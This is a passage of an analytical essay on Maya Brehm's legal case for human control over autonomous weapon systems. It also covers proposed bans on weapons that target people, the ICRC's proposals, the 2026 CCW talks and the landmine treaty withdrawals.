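Sorting also produces errors, and an army that uses such a system has to decide in advance what percentage of wrong targets to accept. Brehm distinguishes this from firing inaccurate artillery, where a commander has to take the inaccuracy into account when ordering the attack. She compares autonomous targeting to mandatory death sentences, which courts have rejected because they leave no room to consider the individual.

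Her last objection is that even experts may be unable to reconstruct why a machine-learning system selected a particular person. When state agents kill someone, human rights law requires an investigation that can establish whether the force was justified. Brehm argues that a state violates the right to life if it uses a weapon whose decisions nobody can investigate. She suggests that people within an AWS's range should be able to challenge its deployment before it harms anyone, just as the European Court already allows some people to challenge secret surveillance without proving that the state spied on them.

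These objections are to a method of choosing targets more than to autonomy. As Brehm partly acknowledges, they also apply to a human drone pilot who strikes on the basis of a computer profile. The points about surveillance and profiling hardly apply to a simple gun that reacts to body heat. The point about investigations is the most useful for regulators, because they can test it by asking a state to explain a particular strike.

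### Four requirements

Brehm draws the argument together in four requirements for the people who use an AWS. They must:

1. Keep enough control to determine in time which law governs the use of force, and adapt the operation if that changes.
2. Stay involved in algorithmic targeting so that they can explain the reasoning behind a decision in the actual circumstances.
3. Take an active, continuous and personal part in every use of force outside combat.
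4. In combat, keep active and constant control over each individual attack, and limit it in space and time so that they can notice changes and respond.

A weapon that meets the third requirement is hardly autonomous, so her position comes close to a ban on autonomous weapons in policing and border control. The fourth requirement is looser, because by "constant" she means continuous or "at least frequent, periodic" control, and she does not specify whether a check every minute or every few hours would be enough.

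The legal limits on an AWS also depend on what counts as one attack. On a narrow reading, a new attack begins whenever the weapon endangers someone, which would allow almost no use of an AWS. On a wide reading, a single attack begins when someone activates the weapon and includes everything it hits afterwards, perhaps over weeks. In her work on explosive weapons, Brehm had worried that judging attacks one at a time hides the total harm. AWS also carry the opposite risk, that an army will call a whole campaign one attack and assess its legality only once. Brehm does not choose between the readings, but insists that an attack must have limits.

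She wanted states to write human control into law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a Geneva Academy news item on the briefing, reports that she called for urgent action and thought the CCW's expert group was well placed to formulate a duty of meaningful human control. The forum is an awkward choice because the CCW deals only with warfare, so its rules would not cover the peacetime border gun, where her legal case is strongest.

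### The case for leaving the law alone

Some governments see no need for new law. Britain told the CCW in 2016 that IHL had accommodated earlier changes in military technology and could deal with more automation. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites a similar view from the United States in 2020.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made a more detailed case in 2013. They pictured an AWS attacking tanks in a remote desert, or operating from warships far from shipping routes. They also proposed software with adjustable limits on expected civilian harm and on doubt about a target.

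Brehm partly agrees, accepting that an AWS can arguably treat objects with the shape and heat signature of enemy tanks as lawful targets if it operates in a restricted area for a limited time. She disagrees about people, larger areas and longer periods, where she relies on the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. She draws on the lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that nobody can settle in advance what will be reasonable in an attack, so a person must remain able to change the decision. This reading is plausible, but states can reasonably dispute it because, as Brehm notes, IHL does not set out a procedure for applying its main targeting rules.

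The claim that IHL is enough does not rebut Brehm's argument about force used outside combat, because it gives no reason to think that IHL governs the shooting of the migrant.

A harder objection is that if an AWS killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a rule requiring human control could lead to more deaths. Brehm replies that human rights law also governs how and why a state decides to kill someone, and that treating people as entries in a category violates their dignity even if fewer people die. This is unlikely to persuade people who care most about the number of deaths, and better data on accuracy would not settle the disagreement.

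Shany and Shereshevsky, two law professors, address this objection. They assume that machines may follow IHL better than people do, but still oppose using them without meaningful human control. They argue that IHL permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier can decide not to shoot, while an AWS would systematically use all the force the law allows. They consider this freedom to hold back fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. Brehm had cited writers on compassion and conscience in 2017, but only to support a case based mainly on legal duties.

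Critics can reply that soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to commit atrocities, and that an army could program a machine to hold fire more often than the law requires. The argument therefore has to rest on the value of the human choice itself, as well as any lives it saves.

Brehm left the conduct of hostilities mainly to IHL, which lawyers usually give priority in combat because it is the more specific law. Shany and Shereshevsky also go further than Brehm here, suggesting that human rights law might count as the more specific law for problems that the drafters of IHL did not foresee, including the loss of human control. If courts accepted this suggestion, a state could no longer avoid the human rights argument by showing that it had used the weapon in battle.

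The debate now also covers software that recommends targets for a person to approve. These systems are not AWS, because a human makes the final decision, but critics fear that people will defer to the software and that their control will be only nominal. Brehm's second requirement already covers this case, because an officer who approves a strike without being able to explain why the software recommended that target does not meet it.

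## Bans on weapons that strike people

Brehm's 2017 argument was strongest outside combat. Her policy note *Targeting people*, which Article 36 published in November 2019, covers only combat in war. In it, the NGO called for a ban on autonomous weapons systems that target people, even in combat.

The weapons Brehm describes use sensors to collect data, software to compare it with a stored target profile, and a gun or warhead that fires when the two match. No sensor can directly detect whether someone is an enemy fighter, so the profile has to rely on "proxy indicators" such as a person's outline, features or gestures.

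### Attacking the wrong people

Brehm doubts that programmers can turn IHL's categories into code, because applying them means judging people's conduct in context. These categories include civilians taking a direct part in the fighting and soldiers who are surrendering. Detecting a gun would not be enough to tell who belongs in which category, even with data on the carrier's clothes, gestures, height and location. A soldier who drops a rifle and lies flat could be surrendering, wounded or taking cover, and the attacker has to work out which.

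When in doubt, attackers must presume that a person is protected. Brehm asks whether sensor data could ever overcome that presumption in battle, when equipment fails and the enemy interferes. She draws on the dispute over "signature strikes", US drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour fitted a terrorist pattern but whose identities were unknown. Critics objected that this method weakened the protection of civilian men of military age. Drone crews reviewed each strike before and during it, a check that an autonomous weapon system would remove.

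An army can also reduce the risk by changing where the machine operates instead of improving the machine. It could order everyone out of an area, control the entrances and then switch the weapon on. Brehm is concerned that this reverses the burden of proof. The attacker should have to show that a person is a lawful target, but in a cleared zone anyone who remains looks like one and may have to show otherwise. People too old or ill to leave would be in particular danger.

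She gives a similar example of an army that fits its medics with electronic tags so that an AWS recognises them. But IHL protects medics because of their work, and the red cross emblem only makes that protection visible. A medic without the emblem is still protected, but a machine that relies on tags may fire at a medic whose tag has failed. This is one of Brehm's best arguments about combat, because it applies even when the weapon works as its makers promised.

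### Wrongs in the decision itself

Brehm then sets aside who dies and looks at how the attacker reaches the decision. She calls algorithmic targeting unreasoned, unaccountable, unjust and inhumane.

It is unreasoned, in her view, because under IHL the people who plan an attack should keep using their judgement as circumstances change, whereas software fixes their decision in advance. She borrows an example from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in which a defence system does not respond to an incoming enemy rocket because friendly forces use the same type. The system applies its categories in a case where they don't serve their purpose. A commander can also decide to spare a lawful target, a freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky made central to their argument six years later.

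In arguing that it is unaccountable, she partly repeats her 2017 point about investigations. She adds that it is unfair to hold commanders responsible for a system they could neither understand nor sufficiently control.

Brehm bases her argument about injustice on the rule that armies may not discriminate by race, sex, religion or similar traits when they apply IHL. A profile may discriminate by design or because of biases in its data, and military and commercial secrecy makes this hard to discover. She also suggests that AWS would discriminate between enemy fighters, since those who face a machine would lose protections that others keep, such as the chance to surrender. This second argument adds little, because denying someone the chance to surrender is already illegal, regardless of how the army treats everyone else.

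Finally, she calls the practice inhumane because it treats people as objects. She quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, who said people become "zeros and ones" in the weapon's sights.

### What if the machines make fewer mistakes?

Brehm rejects the possible reply from supporters of AWS that engineers will solve these problems. She dismisses as "imaginary techno-fixes" proposals such as the "ethical governor", software the roboticist Ronald Arkin had designed that was meant to stop a weapon from making unlawful attacks. She argues that governments should not base today's policy on technology that may never exist, and repeats her 2017 point that applying the law is not a calculation.

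The first argument was reasonable in 2019, but it becomes weaker as the technology improves. It also supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban, because a government could lift a moratorium once someone had built and tested the software.

The second argument is more durable. But a machine can spare people who surrender without understanding what surrender is. It only has to hold fire in the right cases, which frightened or exhausted soldiers often fail to do. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians and fewer surrendering fighters than soldiers did, Brehm's objection that such weapons would kill the wrong people would count in favour of using it.

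That would be difficult to establish, though. Investigators would have to find out who the dead were, and armies often keep poor records of the people they harm. A low error rate in a cleared zone might mainly show that the evacuation had worked. The total number of deaths also depends on how often an army attacks. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill one person in every ten attacks and a machine one in every twenty. If the machine is so cheap and safe to use that the army attacks three times as often, it will wrongly kill 15 people for every 10 the soldiers would have killed.

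If good evidence showed that autonomous weapons reduced deaths overall, the charges of injustice and unaccountability would depend on the particular system. Testers could check whether its errors fell mostly on young men, and engineers might make its choices easier to explain. Brehm's claims that algorithmic killing is unreasoned and inhumane would still apply, because she does not base them on results. But she never says how many extra deaths would be acceptable to keep the decision human. Her reply therefore justifies a ban while the evidence is missing, but it does not show that the ban should remain if there is strong evidence that the weapons save lives.

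### Why the ban is not enough

Brehm points out that states have often regulated weapons according to whether they strike people or objects. They banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers, treated anti-personnel mines more strictly than other mines, and restricted the use of incendiary weapons against people.

She also warns that governments could use a ban on targeting people to leave everything else unregulated. A German army paper from October 2019 raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons meant for use against people, but suggested that banning those would be enough. It defined them very narrowly, as weapons that are intended mainly to use deadly force against people alone, operate without any human influence and learn from experience. A simple gun that fires at body heat would fall outside this definition because it does not learn.

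Many of Brehm's objections also apply to weapons that target objects. An autonomous weapon that targets military trucks will kill the drivers, and it may hit a civilian truck. She accepts that such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances, but does not define those circumstances.

Brehm also rejects limiting rules to "lethal" weapons, although the word is in the official title of the CCW talks. A weapon aimed at vehicles or buildings can kill the people inside. A rule limited to lethal weapons might also not cover a weapon that only injures people, even if it selects its targets by the same method as one that kills. In 2016, Switzerland had argued that AWS should include weapons that injure people, destroy objects or cause damage through cyber operations.

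### The ICRC's own proposal

In April 2018 the ICRC told CCW delegates that ethical concerns "perhaps" ruled out anti-personnel AWS, a remark that Brehm quotes. In May 2021 it formally recommended a ban on AWS that target people. No public document credits Brehm with this position, and the idea predates her 2019 note.

The ICRC repeated the recommendation in June 2026 in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. It wants states to ban unpredictable AWS and those that target people directly. It proposes limits on all other AWS, covering the types of target and where, when, for how long and on what scale armies may use them.

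In August the ICRC proposed draft wording in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The wording would ban weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", and any other weapons whose target profile represents a person. The landmine treaty uses the same three terms to define an anti-personnel mine.

The ICRC also fills a gap that Brehm had left. It proposes that armies use AWS only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The status of other objects can change quickly. A civilian bus may become a lawful target when an army uses it to move troops, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. The chair of the talks had included this restriction in earlier drafts and then removed it.

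In the working paper, the ICRC defends the ban mainly by pointing to likely consequences. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which AWS could target people without a significant risk of breaking IHL. Better technology could weaken this argument more than it could weaken Brehm's claims about the decision itself. But the ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Greater accuracy would not remove that danger, and may make the weapons even more useful to someone who wants to kill civilians.

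### What governments decided in 2026

The draft that the CCW's expert group considered in August and September contained no ban on AWS that target people. The ICRC called this a serious weakness but still considered the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations. It wanted the ban in the eventual treaty but did not make it a condition for starting negotiations.

The group finished its work early on 5 September. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), welcomed the final report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But states including Russia and the United States had insisted on cuts, which removed references to ethics, explainability and traceability and narrowed the report's coverage from all international law to international humanitarian law. These cuts went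 against Brehm's 2019 argument that ethics and human rights should be central to the response.

By then 76 states supported negotiations, and 70 of them were voting members of the CCW, a majority. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots midway through the CCW's review conference in November, gave a higher count. But the CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision that all the others support.

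The conference ended on 21 November. ABC News, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed full negotiations.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about 2 a.m. delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, presents the result as a failure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as disappointing.

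The mandate's wording supports Løvold's view more than Nakamitsu's. States may still agree on a binding protocol, which could include a ban on targeting people. But the mandate does not require them to discuss any prohibition, and Russia or the United States can veto one.

### The landmine precedent

States that want a ban could negotiate it outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. After the CCW's 1996 rules stopped short of a ban, a group of governments led by Canada organised separate talks, and in 1997 they adopted the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention.

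Brehm had returned to the ICRC by the time she defended this treaty in an article with Cordula Droege, the organisation's chief legal officer. The article appeared on the ICRC's blog on 13 March 2025, when several European governments were considering leaving the treaty. It does not discuss autonomous weapons, but Brehm's 2019 note cited mines as a precedent for banning them.

The humanitarian argument for banning anti-personnel mines is that the victim sets off the mine, whether that person is a soldier or a child. Civilians made up 84% of recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war in 2023. That figure includes improvised mines and unexploded shells, so it does not show how many civilians would die in a minefield that a regular army had fenced and mapped. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 833 recorded casualties that year, the most since 2011, and the war in Ukraine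 was a main reason.

The ban on anti-personnel mines still allows states to use anti-vehicle mines, and explosive charges that a soldier sets off by cable or radio. Whether the treaty bans a device therefore depends partly on who triggers the explosion, which is close to Brehm's concern about human control over autonomous weapons.

Droege and Brehm disagree with governments that say modern mines are safe enough if they switch off or destroy themselves. They reply that these mines are just as indiscriminate while active, and that some will fail to self-destruct. If artillery scatters thousands of them, even a low failure rate leaves many live mines behind. The treaty bans these mines too, whatever their failure rate.

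### The security case for leaving

Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the first by any state, had already taken effect in March 2025. On 18 March, five days after the article appeared, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the landmine treaty too. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed the freedom to use new weapons to defend the alliance's eastern flank. They promised to keep obeying IHL and protecting civilians.

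All four countries left, as did Finland. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

Droege and Brehm had already answered much of this argument. They cite a 1996 study of 26 conflicts, commissioned by the ICRC, which found that anti-personnel mines had only limited military use. Military officers from 19 countries endorsed the study. It found that troops with the right equipment could breach minefields fairly quickly, and that mines worked only when soldiers also covered the area with fire. Mines also injured the forces that laid them, and armies rarely managed to mark and map them properly in battle. A panel of senior military experts reaffirmed the findings in 2004. Droege and Brehm add that the commanders of the Latvian and Estonian forces had recently made statements supporting them.

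This evidence is useful but old, and the ICRC was campaigning against mines when it commissioned the study. The article also leaves out Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, which dense Russian minefields helped to stall. That example is also inconclusive, because the Russians had laid anti-vehicle mines too, which the treaty allows. But a government planning to cover its minefields with artillery and drones could reasonably doubt that a 1996 study applies to it.

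The legal case against using mines is stronger than the case against leaving the treaty. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, so a state cannot justify using them in self-defence while it is still a member. A member may leave after six months' notice, the procedure the five European states followed, unless it is at war, in which case it must remain a member until the war ends. Ukraine, which is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, a step the treaty does not provide for.

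Droege and Brehm also argue that if some states may drop a humanitarian rule when they feel threatened, others will claim the same right, and the rule will fail in the wars states wrote it for. They add that keeping the ban helps protect a country's own civilians, who may have to live among the mines after the fighting.

An AWS treaty would face similar pressure. States with long borders and few soldiers have an obvious reason to want weapons that can guard the border unaided, and a ban that lets members leave at six months' notice would restrain them only while they felt reasonably safe. In March 2026, ThePrint carried a report that mentioned the landmine withdrawals among the tensions surrounding that month's AWS talks.
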